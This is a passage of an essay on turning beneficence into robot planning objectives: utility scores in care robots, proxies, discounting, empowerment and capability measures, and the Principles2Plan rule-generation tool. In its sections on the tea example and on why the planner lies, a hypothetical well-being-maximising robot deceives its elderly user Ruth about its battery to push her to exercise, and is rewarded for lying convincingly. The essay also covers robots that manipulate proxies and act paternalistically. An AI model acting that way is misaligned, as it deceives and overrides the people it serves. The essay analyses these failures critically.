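*The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) sketched a home robot that would choose its actions by their effect on human well-being. The design is based on utilitarianism, which holds that an action is right if it produces at least as much well-being as any alternative. Critics had objected that no machine can know an action's actual consequences in advance, or calculate all of them for everyone. Cloos answered that most utilitarians use the principle as a standard of rightness and don't require anyone to use it to make decisions. His robot would take the action with the highest *expected utility*, the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

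The decision software, which Cloos called the Wellnet, has four parts:

- The *User Network* estimates the person's health. It is a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect, such as the chance of a stroke given high blood pressure. A medical questionnaire adjusts the probabilities to the user. The network is *dynamic*, which means that it repeats at every time step, so the robot can combine new readings from a wearable sensor with its previous estimate and predict what comes next.
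- The *Environment Network* does the same for the home. It holds the probability of a fall on a wet floor or of carbon monoxide poisoning, and it maps where the dangers are.
- The *Decision Network* joins the two and adds the robot's possible actions and the utility of each outcome. Death scores −1000 and optimal vital signs score +1000.
- The *Wellnet Planner* turns all this into a Markov decision process and computes a policy. The designer's choice of rewards settles conflicts such as speed against safety.

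Cloos thought that vital signs made the scale less arbitrary, because the best blood pressure for a human being is a biological fact. The scale also needs numbers for readings between the best and the worst, and he suggests −800, for example, for a temperature of 104°F (40°C). A planner that maximises expected utility uses such numbers to compare risks. Suppose a drastic treatment leads either to death, with probability *p*, or to perfect vital signs. Its expected utility is −1000*p* + 1000(1 − *p*), which is better than −800 whenever *p* is below 0.9. The robot would therefore choose a treatment that kills eight patients in ten over leaving the fever alone. Cloos surely didn't intend this. A smaller penalty for the fever would reduce the risk the robot accepts, but knowing which vital signs are normal doesn't determine how much smaller the penalty should be.

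Making tea is one of the three household tasks he discusses, along with mopping the floor and cleaning the kitchen counter. The robot mainly has to check that the stove is off, since a burner left on could cause a burn or a fire. In version 1.0, "well-being" means survival, and the robot has no measure of whether anyone enjoys the tea. Version 2.0 would add pleasure and pain, estimated partly from a health questionnaire, and the robot would suggest exercise or listen to the user's troubles. In version 3.0, well-being is close to happiness, or something like a good life, and because happiness depends on other people, the robot would consider a second person too.

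Cloos reported no prototype and no test. He assumed that the robot could already see, move around and handle objects, and he wanted to start with one user in a laboratory full of sensors. The medical content was also risky. If the robot recognised a stroke, it would call an ambulance, give oxygen and hand the person a chewable aspirin, all of which Cloos described as non-threatening. But bleeding causes some strokes, and aspirin can make bleeding worse, so first-aid advice today is not to give aspirin to someone who may be having a stroke. A robot designed to raise well-being can still do harm if its model of the body is wrong.

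### Robots trained on a well-being score

Researchers have since trained robot controllers on scores of this kind, mostly with simulated people. Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance*, designed a robot caregiver for people with mild or moderate dementia. It prompts them through everyday tasks, such as finding three items on a shopping list. At each step it can stay silent, encourage the person, give a hint or give an explicit instruction. It learns which to choose from these rewards:

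| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| The person finishes a subtask | +50 |
| The person finishes the whole task | +20 |
| The robot skips a subtask after five attempts | −10 |
| The person is angry | −5 |
| The person is forgetful, confused or disengaged | −1 for each |
| Another attempt, or another time step | −1 for each |
| The subtask took encouragement, a hint or an instruction | −1, −3 or −5 |

The researchers included the last row because they wanted people to do as much as possible for themselves, which they hoped might also slow the disease. The robot learned to encourage someone who was angry and to give explicit instructions to someone who was both forgetful and confused. It averaged about 140 points, compared with about 70 for a robot that chose at random. However, the researchers had set the points and written the simulated patient's reactions, so the result shows that the learning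 method worked but provides little evidence about what would help a real patient.

The table also contains judgements about what matters. If an angry person makes five attempts in a row, the anger subtracts 25 points, half of what one finished subtask adds. A daughter who saw her father lose his temper five times over a tin of soup might think his anger mattered more than finishing the shopping list. She might also disagree that his going quiet is only a fifth as bad as his getting angry.

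*Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a robot for reminiscence therapy, in which someone with dementia talks about memories that a picture brings back. In each round the robot scores the patient's response, mood and clarity of mind. A relevant answer to a difficult question earns 3 points, and silence loses 2. A positive mood earns 2, a neutral one earns 1, and a negative one loses 3. Being clear-headed earns 2, and confusion loses 2.5. A clear-headed patient who answers a difficult question well but is upset by the memory scores 3 − 3 + 2 = 2. A clear-headed patient who sits cheerfully and says nothing scores −2 + 2 + 2 = 2. According to the formula, they are doing equally well. That might be right, but a family or a nurse would want to discuss it.

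To train the robot faster, the researchers estimated which actions cause which changes in the patient. For instance, when a patient in a neutral mood was confused and gave an irrelevant answer, explaining the question raised the expected reward by 4.3 points more than asking an easy one. Two nurse practitioners who specialise in dementia reviewed the causal diagram and found it matched what they knew of dementia care. Their review covered what affects a patient's mood and engagement, but a causal diagram can't show how much a good mood is worth relative to a good answer.

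In practice, people have used well-being robots mostly as coaches that lead exercises from positive psychology, meditation or cognitive behavioural therapy. *Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing* (2025) describes one that 17 employees of a technology company used over repeated sessions. "Well-being" is narrower here than in philosophy. *Welfare*, from the HRI Value Compass guide to values in human-robot interaction research, uses the word only for mental welfare, such as comfort and peace of mind, and treats physical welfare separately, so Ruth's hip would not be part of her well-being by that definition.

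### What the robot can measure, and for how long

No sensor measures how well someone's life is going, so the planner uses a *proxy*, something measurable that usually accompanies it. For Ruth, the designer might choose the number of steps she walks, her mood or the doses of medicine she takes. A robot that maximises steps has a reason to leave her glasses in the next room, so that she has to walk to get them. One that maximises her mood would do better by never mentioning the physiotherapist, and one that counts doses would keep pressing her to take a tablet that makes her dizzy.

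Coaching robots have similar proxies. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, *Exploring Causality for HRI* (2025) modelled how a coach's behaviour affected the pleasantness of people's facial expressions and how long they spoke. Both can mislead, because people smile out of politeness and some talk longer when they are upset. It is more usual to ask people directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, psychologists measure happiness with self-reports or daily questionnaires, and many seem to assume that a life goes well to the extent that the person is contented with it. Others reject that assumption and favour something closer to an objective list. A designer who adopts a standard questionnaire therefore takes a side in this dispute, perhaps without noticing.

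Shah and Mukhanov (2026), in *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue*, complain that much of the evidence on such coaches comes from self-reports or short encounters with a researcher present. They instead analysed 4,352 messages that 38 students exchanged with a chatbot coach over time, and found that the students often steered the conversation. Transcripts can show how people use a coach, but they can't establish whether it improves their lives.

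The designer also decides when the score stops counting. *Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing* concludes that improving mental well-being takes time and usually more than one session. Both dementia robots stop counting at the end of a session or task. If the woman who was upset by a memory lies awake that night, her score doesn't change. The reminiscence robot also loses 200 points if a session ends early, which is more than 28 perfect rounds could earn at 7 points each. The formula makes no exception for a patient who has simply had enough for the day. (The researchers did add a separate rule that offers the patient a choice if distress or confusion persists.)

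Even within a session, both robots discount future rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step. The reminiscence robot earns 15 points for reaching the fiftieth round, but at the start those points are worth only 15 × 0.95⁴⁹, or about 1.2. Discounting is useful because predictions about distant events are less reliable and because it keeps endless sums finite, but neither reason implies that a patient's comfort matters less at the end of a session than at the beginning.

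### The tea case: how much is health worth?

Under this reading, the planner scores each option for Ruth by comfort + *w* × health, where *w* is the number of comfort points that one health point is worth. What she asked for now counts only through its effect on her comfort.

| Option | Score | *w* = 0.2 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Fetch the tea | 8 | **8** | 8 | 8 |
| B. Offer to walk with her | 7 + 3*w* | 7.6 | **8.5** | 13 |
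| C. Refuse openly | 2 + 6*w* | 3.2 | 5 | 14 |
| D. Pretend the battery is low | 4 + 6*w* | 5.2 | 7 | **16** |

A and B tie when 8 = 7 + 3*w*, which gives *w* = 1/3. B and D tie when 7 + 3*w* = 4 + 6*w*, which gives *w* = 1. So the robot fetches the tea if *w* is below 1/3, offers to walk with Ruth if it is between 1/3 and 1, and lies to her if it is above 1. It never refuses openly (C), because lying (D) does as much for her health and leaves her 2 points more comfortable.

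The calculation treats comfort and recovery as simultaneous, but she gets the tea this afternoon and a stronger hip only later. Suppose that *w* is 1.5 and the planner discounts by 0.95 per day. If its model counts the health points today, the robot lies to her. If the model counts them two weeks from now, they are multiplied by 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49. The effective weight is then 0.73, and the robot offers to walk with her. With a delay of thirty days, the effective weight is 0.32, and it fetches the tea. The robot's choice changes with the assumed delay, even though the designer's view of how much her hip matters stays the same.

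### Why the planner lies

A planner that scores only well-being doesn't penalize deception, because the comfort and health scores don't measure it. Without option D, the robot would keep offering to walk with her until *w* reached 5/3, then refuse. With option D, it lies instead of making that honest offer when *w* is between 1 and 5/3.

One reply is that lying tends to backfire. Ruth may discover that the battery was full and stop trusting the robot, and a planner with a long enough horizon would include that loss. But if she would lose 20 points by finding out, and the lie beats the offer by 3 points at *w* = 2, the robot still lies when the chance of discovery is below 15%. The objective also rewards the robot for avoiding discovery, so lying scores higher when the robot is more convincing or the user is easier to fool.

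The designer could instead count deception as bad for Ruth in itself. DeGrazia's account goes some way towards this, since it gives less weight to contentment that rests on an illusion. If the deception costs her more than 2 points, D falls below C at every weight and the robot never lies. But a robot that measures her mood won't detect that cost unless she finds out, so the designer has to enter it by hand. (Penalties and constraints that protect her autonomy could stop the lie too, but they rest on a different principle.)

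The problem arises in practice in dementia care, where human carers sometimes tell untruths to spare people distress. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) discusses several such techniques and reaches no clear consensus on whether they are acceptable. It still advises that assistive robots should behave in ways that enhance emotional and physical well-being. A planner with that as its only objective would use any of these techniques that enhanced well-being.

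### Who should set the weight?

The best argument for this reading is that getting what one asks for can do serious harm, and people often want help from someone who takes this into account. Another 2026 paper titled *Position*, on language models, argues that when users ask about relationships, hard decisions or long-term goals, the answer they want to hear is frequently different from the one that serves them best. It proposes that providers offer at least one mode that aims at long-term well-being, with rewards for results such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. Users would have to choose this mode, which partly meets the worry about paternalism, because anyone who wants a machine that simply does as it is told can have one.

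Professionals also have to judge other people's interests every day. Marckmann and Hirsch (2025), in *Beneficence‐Based Obligations and Ethics Consultation in Assisted Dying*, note that doctors must recommend treatments and decide which ones are futile, sometimes for patients who can't decide and whose wishes nobody knows. They need some objective basis for this. One candidate is what the philosopher Dan Brock called primary functions, which are abilities such as moving around, communicating and reasoning that are useful in nearly any life. Ruth's physiotherapist relies on the same idea when she tells Ruth to walk.

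The main objection is that the designer's idea of a good life enters the planner as a number. Yuan and colleagues' points for anger and silence are one example, and Ruth would never see *w* unless someone showed her. More general proposals have the same problem. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) suggests that AI systems maximise *R* = αΠ + β*F*, where Π is profit or output, *F* is human flourishing, and α and β are weights. In an economy of abundance, β would approach 1 and flourishing would become the dominant aim. But if Π is in dollars and *F* runs from 0 to 1, profit still dominates when β is 1 unless α is tiny. The choice of units can matter as much as the choice of weights and is easier to overlook.

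Alongside the three familiar families of theory, *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes *perfectionist* theories, on which living well means developing virtues such as courage and practical wisdom. It doesn't choose among the four, because their goods support one another. Virtues help people reach meaningful goals, which bring satisfaction and happiness. These goods often do support one another, but they conflict when Ruth wants to sit and her hip needs exercise. A planner that adds up scores then has to give some weight to each, and it can't get those weights from an approach that doesn't choose between the theories.

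Marckmann and Hirsch offer a better way to divide the work, although they developed it for a much graver decision. They argue that professionals can recognise from outside that illness has badly damaged someone's well-being, but that only the patient can say when life has become so bad that dying would be preferable, because a pluralistic society has no agreed standard for that point. Even people with locked-in syndrome, who have lost almost all movement and speech, differ widely in how they rate their own lives. Applied to the tea case, this suggests that the physiotherapist should fill in the health column and Ruth should set *w*. She doesn't need to name a number. If she says that on most days she would rather be offered a walk than have the tea brought straight away, her *w* is above 1/3.

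This lets the person set the weight instead of the designer, but it doesn't stop the robot from lying. Suppose Ruth cares about her recovery more than almost anything and sets *w* at 2. The robot will then pretend that its battery is low, though it would have told her the truth if she had cared less about recovering.

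## Does it mean widening what the person can do?

The well-being planner scores only how things turn out for Ruth. A third reading of beneficence gives most weight to what she could have chosen. On this reading, benefiting someone means expanding what they are really able to do and be, then leaving the choice to them.

Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed this idea as the *capability approach*. Sen calls what a person achieves a *functioning*, and *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) quotes his definition: "the various things a person may value doing or being". A *capability* is a functioning that is really open to someone. According to *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025), Nussbaum calls capabilities substantial freedoms and leaves it to each person whether to use them. Two women might both spend the afternoon in an armchair, one because she preferred her book to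 a walk to the shops, while the other can't stand up without help. They do the same thing, but the second woman lacks a capability. A robot that helps her stand benefits her even if she then sits down again to read.

On the capability reading, being unable to go outside is bad for the man in the care home even though he has stopped wanting to. A robot that makes the trip possible has therefore helped him, and he can still choose to stay in.

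### A formal model of benefit

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, put the approach into mathematical notation. They describe a way of living as a list of functionings, *b*, which depends on four things:

*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

Here *x* is the person's resources, including information. *c* is her characteristics, such as strong legs or the ability to read, and *s* is the condition of her society, such as its bus routes and customs. *f* is the use she makes of it all. At any moment she can choose *f*, and she can choose *x* from what she is able to obtain, but she has to take *c* and *s* as they are. The model then defines three sets:

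- Her *freedoms*, *Q*, are all the lists *b* that she could achieve.
- Her *real freedoms*, *Q*\*, are the members of *Q* that keep her at or above a minimum level of every fundamental capability. Nussbaum names ten of these, including bodily health, affiliation, play and control over one's environment.
- Her *maximal life plans*, *M*, are the members of *Q* that no other member beats by her own considered values.

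One way of living beats another only if it is at least as good for each of her life goals and better for at least one. If one life is better for her work and another is better for her family, neither beats the other and both belong to *M*. London and Heidari avoid a single scale because they don't want to assume that every part of a life can be traded against every other part. Using the weight *w* in the well-being planner means assuming that comfort and health can be traded against each other.

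A robot *improves* a set if every old option has a counterpart in the new set that is at least as good, and at least one has a counterpart that is strictly better. Improving any of the three sets is a benefit, but London and Heidari call it meaningful only if it improves *Q*\* or *M*. A voice-controlled speaker lets someone play music without reaching for her phone. That improves *Q*, judged by her passing preferences, but for many people it makes no difference to their basic capabilities or their plans. Nearly every product improves *Q* for somebody, so a weaker standard would let almost any manufacturer claim that its product benefits people.

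Their example of meaningful benefit is an older adult in the early stages of cognitive decline who finds it harder to plan meals, stay within her budget and avoid buying the same thing twice. A system that plans meals with her, checks the ingredients and helps with the recipe steps can let her keep cooking. That matters to her whether cooking is one of her pleasures or only a chore she has to manage to stay independent.

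The formula for an improvement doesn't quite match the explanation that goes with it, which describes expanding the set or replacing an option with a better one. Suppose a robot makes it possible for a keen gardener to look after her grandchildren on weekdays, which would be better for her family life but worse for the garden. She has gained a life plan. Nothing she can now do is strictly better than anything she could do before, though, so the formula finds no improvement. It also has the opposite fault. If *Q* already contains one option that is better than another, then *Q* counts as improved even when the robot does nothing, because the test can compare two options that she had all along. (*M* avoids this second fault, since no plan in it beats another.)

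A planner would apply the formula as written, including both faults, even though they look easy to repair. London and Heidari offer their model as a common vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, and say they don't currently intend anyone to automate it.

### Empowerment

A planner works with states, actions and probabilities, and the nearest thing to a capability that it can compute from them is *empowerment*. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced this measure in 2005. It says, in bits, how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the definition for someone who starts in state *s*, takes a sequence of actions *A* and ends in state *S′*:

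E(*s*) = max over p(*A* | *s*) of [ H(*S′* | *s*) − H(*S′* | *A*, *s*) ]

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The first term is an observer's uncertainty about where the person will end up. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows what she did. The difference, called *mutual information*, measures how much her actions determine the outcome. The planner maximizes it over every way of assigning probabilities to her actions, which gives the *channel capacity*, the quantity engineers use to measure how much information a telephone line can carry. The planner uses these probabilities only to measure her options, not to predict what she will do.

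If every action has a certain outcome, the second term is zero, and the first is largest when all the end states she can reach are equally likely. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of those states, so four states give 2 bits and eight give 3. Unreliable help reduces empowerment. If a robot always brings Ruth the drink she asks for, tea or coffee, she has 1 bit. If it mishears one order in ten and brings the other drink, she has about 0.53 bits, and if it picks a drink at random, she has none.

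### Robots that clear the way

Du and colleagues added the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to the robot's ordinary reward for things like avoiding collisions. In their example, a person is in a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry her to the other end or move the objects so that she can walk. Their method has the robot move the objects, without asking or guessing where she is going.

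They first tested it on a grid, where a simulated person tried to reach a goal that the robot couldn't see. Only the robot could move the blocks in her way. In the hardest version, she started in the centre with a block on every side.

| Robot's method | Reached the goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infer the goal from two wrong candidates | 55% | 3.3 |
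| Infer the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximise empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Know the goal from the start | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference is therefore better when the list of candidate goals is short and correct. When it failed, the robot had pushed a block onto the person's real goal. She then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no further evidence about her goal, and neither moved again. A robot maximising her empowerment would have pulled the block away.

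Empowerment is slow to calculate in anything larger than a grid, so for a study with 20 people, Du and colleagues used a rough substitute, the spread of final positions across ten random simulated continuations. The participants played Lunar Lander, a difficult game about steering a spacecraft onto a marked site with three thrusters. A software copilot could override their controls but couldn't see the site. They landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that also earned reward for empowerment. They agreed more strongly that the second copilot made parts of the task easier, and they rated their control over the lander higher, though the difference in control ratings wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. Some said that the second copilot steadied the craft but limited their use of the left and right thrusters.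 When empowerment was weighted too heavily, the copilot hovered and kept them from landing.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the method work in larger settings. They trained one neural network to predict later states from the present state and the person's current action, and another to predict them from the present state alone. The robot earns reward for bringing about situations where the first network predicts much better than the second, because there the person's action makes a difference to what happens later. On the original grid with two blocks, the new method did about as well as the old one but learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did much better than the old method, which did worse than a robot that moved at random.

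They also tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game, where a simulated partner that had learned to imitate human players took the place of a real person. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91.3 points with the new assistant and 5.1 with the 2020 method. An assistant that inferred the partner's reward scored 39.2, but one that acted at random scored 69.3, so this is weak evidence against goal inference done well.

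The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, more empowerment of this kind raises the guaranteed minimum for people's average reward. One assumption is that people's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states of the world. This isn't true of a home, where hardly anyone wants the kettle on the floor.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to programming assistants. Their assistant learns to write only the predictable code and to stop where the programmer has a decision to make. In a study of 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often. A home robot could similarly boil the water and then let Ruth choose the tea. But people shouldn't always hand over predictable work. Ruth's walk to the kitchen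 is the most predictable part of making tea, and her hip needs the exercise.

All these results concern one person at a time. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports that the same objective can reduce what someone else is able to do.

### The tea case: what could Ruth do in six weeks?

Suppose the robot follows the same policy for six weeks. The planner then counts the different outcomes Ruth can bring about, some on foot and some by asking the robot. The counts are invented, like the other numbers.

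| Policy | On foot | By asking | Total | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Fetch the tea | 2 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| B. Offer to walk with her, and fetch it if she declines | 6 | 6 | 12 | 3.6 |
| C. Refuse openly | 8 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| D. Pretend the battery is low | 8 | 0 | 8 | 3 |

If the robot always fetches, Ruth hardly walks and can do only two things on foot. If it always refuses or pretends, her legs are strongest, but she gets nothing by asking. B is best because it preserves both her ability to walk and her ability to get things by asking.

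The result depends on what the designer counts. A physiotherapist might count only what Ruth can do on foot, in which case C and D score 8, B scores 6 and A scores 2. More generally, let *q* be the weight of an outcome she gets by asking, relative to one she achieves on foot. B then scores 6 + 6*q*, so it beats C and D, which still score 8, whenever *q* is above 1/3. One reason to set *q* below 1 is London and Heidari's warning that people who rely on a system for things that matter to them become vulnerable to its faults. If *q* is the chance that the robot is working when Ruth needs it, B is still the best policy for a robot that is out of order half the time.

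The designer also has to decide when two outcomes are different. The table treats tea that Ruth makes and tea that the robot brings as separate outcomes. Suppose instead that only having the tea matters, and that the six things she can get on foot under B are the same six that the robot would fetch. Then A and B both give her 6 outcomes, C and D give her 8, and the robot stops helping. The capability approach supports counting the two cups of tea separately, because functionings include what a person does as well as what she has. The definition of empowerment doesn't require this, because the count depends on how the designer describes the states.

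C and D tie in every version of the count, so when they score highest, the count gives the planner no basis for choosing an honest refusal over a lie. London and Heidari do treat deception as a wrong in itself, and in their model the robot deprives Ruth of a resource when it misinforms her about the battery. The planner could count this loss only if its states included what Ruth believes she can ask for.

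### Options nobody wants

Empowerment counts every difference that a person can make, including those she doesn't care about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example of the harm this can do. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The robot can either give her a board with seven switches that do nothing useful or let her pursue her goals. With the board, she can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Without it, she can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none of them, which makes 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore gives her the board, and she can't achieve any of her goals. The researchers prove that adding switches and steps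 can make the board's advantage in empowerment arbitrarily large.

One reply is to count goals instead of states. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power as

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ

The sum runs over every goal *g* that she might have. *C*(*g*) is the probability that she would achieve *g* if she tried, discounted for delay, and ζ is a number above 1, for which they suggest 2. If she can achieve any of *k* goals for certain, her power is log₂ *k* bits, as in the simple case of empowerment, but with goals in place of states. The exponent ζ gives more weight to goals that she can achieve reliably. With ζ = 2, two certain goals are worth 1 bit, but four goals that she would achieve half the time are worth log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

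This measure also accounts for people's mistakes. Suppose Ruth would pick the tea she wants 88% of the time from a choice of two, 60% of the time from six, and only 13% of the time from fifty. With ζ = 2, the best number to offer her is six, and offering fifty would leave her with less power than offering one. A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many as it could. In another of their examples, the person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the robot should ideally ask for confirmation once before acting. This is all theory so far, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach before anyone relies on it.

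When a measure counts goals, the hard part is deciding which goals to list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that a different list gives different numbers, and they don't claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself. London and Heidari would use Ruth's own considered values to decide which options matter, but then the robot has to learn those values, which brings back all the problems of inferring what people want. Heitzig and Potham object that this approach needs a deep understanding of meaning, and that a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile. They would draw up the possible goals from what language models have learned about people in general. Such a list would probably include a hot drink, but it could easily omit tea in Ruth's late husband's mug.

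They also suggest weighting each goal by the probability that the person has it, as a compromise. A robot that knows nothing about Ruth would then keep many options open and concentrate on fewer as it learned more about her. The grid experiment supports this, since inferring the goal was faster when the candidate goals were right and empowerment was safer when they were wrong.

### People who would rather be served

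Some people would prefer the robot to carry them down the hallway. A 90-year-old man with a few weeks to live might want the robot to lift him into the chair by the window every morning. If it taught him to move himself with a sliding board, he could do more, but he would spend much of his remaining time practising. Neither empowerment nor the count for Ruth includes the effort and pain of gaining an ability.

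Defenders of the capability reading can reply that he gains an option when the robot lifts him on request, just as Ruth gains six by asking. That is a good reason to count what people can do by asking, but it helps less when one choice closes off others. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child and can then travel to far fewer places on holiday. A robot that maximised their options would have a reason to obstruct that choice. The copilot that hovered had the same problem, because landing ends the game. Heitzig and Potham partly answer this. Their robot may delay an irreversible order but will eventually obey, because a person can't achieve an option that the robot never lets her take.

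Ruth's case is harder because the table's six outcomes on foot under B assume that she often accepts the robot's offer to walk. If she always declines, B has the same result as A, and she ends up with two. In principle, a capability is hers whether or not she uses it, but muscles weaken without use. London and Heidari recognise that people's characteristics change with practice, but their model covers only the moment of the interaction and holds those characteristics fixed. A planner that looks six weeks ahead has to include the change, and that can favour pressing Ruth to walk today so that she will be free to choose later. In elder care this aim is called enablement, and a robot that pursues it against her wishes is acting paternalistically.

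### Influence is not yet capability

Even when all the options are worth having, a measure in bits can fail to capture what Sen and Nussbaum meant. One problem is that, to make the method practical, Myers and colleagues approximate empowerment with *effective empowerment*, the influence of a person's actions given how she actually behaves. If Ruth always asks for tea at four o'clock, her action at four contributes zero bits because it never varies, however many other things she could have done. The approximation therefore loses Sen's distinction between what people do and what they could do. The original definition keeps it, because it considers every way she might act.

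Another problem is that information doesn't depend on whether people get what they intended. Suppose a robot brings coffee whenever Ruth asks for tea, and tea whenever she asks for coffee. Her orders still determine the drink completely, so she has 1 bit, the same as with a robot that gets it right. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that rewiring an interface so that every goal produces the wrong result doesn't change the information that outcomes carry about a person's goal. Ruth would soon learn to order the opposite of what she wanted, but someone with dementia might not. A count of achievable goals avoids the problem if it includes a realistic model of how the person behaves.

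The last difficulty is that a bit counts the same whichever options it comes from. If a robot sets up ten new television channels and leaves its charging dock across the front door, Ruth's total may go up even though she can no longer leave the house. London and Heidari would rule this out, because they consider an interaction impermissible if it leaves her unable to live above the minimum on every fundamental capability at once, whatever else she gains. A designer could use that rule as a constraint and let the planner maximise achievable goals among the plans that satisfy it. Somebody would still have to decide which capabilities get a minimum and how high to set it, and those decisions amount to a short objective list of what is good for people.

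## How is the word "beneficence" turned into a plan, and what is lost?

All three readings require somebody to enter a view about what is good for people into the planner. In the examples so far, a designer did this by hand, which takes time and has to be repeated for every new situation. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) describes a prototype in which the user supplies a principle such as beneficence and a language model proposes what it should mean in a particular setting.

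The same principle can support different actions in different settings. A self-driving car might be right to take an unauthorised shortcut if its passenger urgently needs a hospital, but the same shortcut would be a needless risk on a leisure trip.

### From a word to a set of costs

The user works through four pages:

1. On the input page, the user uploads the planning problem in PDDL, the standard language for describing states, actions and goals to a planner. They add the starting situation, any assumptions and the principles they want the robot to follow. The language model then writes rules in plain English, each with *ethical features* that count for or against a plan. Dishonesty, for example, is a negative feature.
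2. On the rules page, the user reads the model's reason for each rule and can change rules, delete them or add new ones. They then give every feature a level of significance from 1 to 5.
3. On the code page, the user checks the language model's translation of the rules into PDDL-Ethical, an extension of PDDL. Another program converts this code into ordinary PDDL, where the features become action costs.
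4. On the output page, the user sees the plan that a classical planner found with these costs, next to the plan it finds without them. (A classical planner assumes that every action has one certain effect.)

The language model never selects the robot's actions, and if the plan looks wrong, the user can trace it back to a rule or a level and change that. But the model determines which reading of beneficence the user sees first. For Ruth, it might propose "bring people what they ask for" or "encourage people to exercise", both fair interpretations of the word. A user correcting the rules on the list may not notice that a whole reading is missing.

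The goal in the uploaded problem also settles part of the moral question before the user names any principle, because the planner must reach that goal and the rules only affect how it does so. If the goal is "Ruth has tea", a refusal that leaves her without tea doesn't count as a plan, however strongly the rules favour it. To let the planner consider all four options in the tea case, the user would have to write a looser goal, such as "the robot has dealt with Ruth's request".

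### The same levels, different plans

Zhong and colleagues don't state how much cost each level of significance adds, and the amount can change the plan. Suppose the user chooses the looser goal and approves the features in this table, with the levels in brackets. The features and levels are invented.

| Option | Features | Cost = level | Cost = 10 to the power of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Fetch the tea | No exercise (3) | **3** | 1,000 |
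| B. Offer to walk with her | Delays the tea (2), interrupts her reading (2) | 4 | **200** |
| C. Refuse openly | Denies her request (4) | 4 | 10,000 |
| D. Pretend the battery is low | Denies her request (4), dishonesty (5) | 9 | 110,000 |

If each feature's penalty equals its level, the robot fetches the tea, because the two small faults of the offer add up to more than the one larger fault of fetching. If each level's penalty is ten times that of the level below, the robot offers to walk with her. The first scale lets small goods together outweigh a bigger one, while the second works almost like a priority order. Someone who picks a number from 1 to 5 needs to know which scale they are using.

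The table also penalizes the robot for leaving out a benefit, namely exercise. In *Generating preferred plans with ethical features*, Jedwabny (2021) similarly converted an earlier version of these rules into *soft goals*, conditions that a plan should meet if possible but may miss for a penalty.

The translation also removes uncertainty. A classical planner gives the offer one certain effect, so the user has to decide in advance whether Ruth will accept it. The model cannot represent *p*, the probability that she would rather walk, which determined when it was worth asking her.

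### What the test scores measure

*Generation of Ethical Rules Using Large Language Models*, by the same three researchers, tests the underlying method on nine planning scenarios in three domains, according to a summary on the research group's page, *Machine Ethics*. The generated rules had an average similarity of 0.82 as measured by Sentence-BERT, a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. Code generation succeeded in 82.2% of cases "with minimal manual edits". Zhong and colleagues call these results "not exceptional" but promising. They used an open language model from early 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

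Higher scores would still not show that the rules were good. "Remind Ruth to walk before you bring the tea" and "bring Ruth the tea before you remind her to walk" contain nearly the same words, so a similarity score could be high even though only the first delays her tea. If the researchers compared the rules with ones a person had written, a perfect score would show only that the model agreed with that person. The code score shows that roughly one translation attempt in six failed, but a badly chosen rule can still be translated perfectly.

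Neither figure measures whether the people a robot helps would be happy with its plan. The paper on the prototype reports no trial with users either, and it acknowledges a more basic problem. Users have to check PDDL code, but most of the intended users are unlikely to know the language. A geriatric nurse could improve the rules on the second page but be unable to tell whether the code on the third page matched them.

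### Ranking values instead of pricing them

In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) rank values by priority instead of using costs. They write each value in *linear temporal logic*, which adds terms for time, such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until", to ordinary true-or-false statements. A designer can therefore require that the robot not boil the kettle until Ruth confirms she wants tea. A check on the final state alone would miss a violation of this rule, because the tea is the same whether or not the robot waited.

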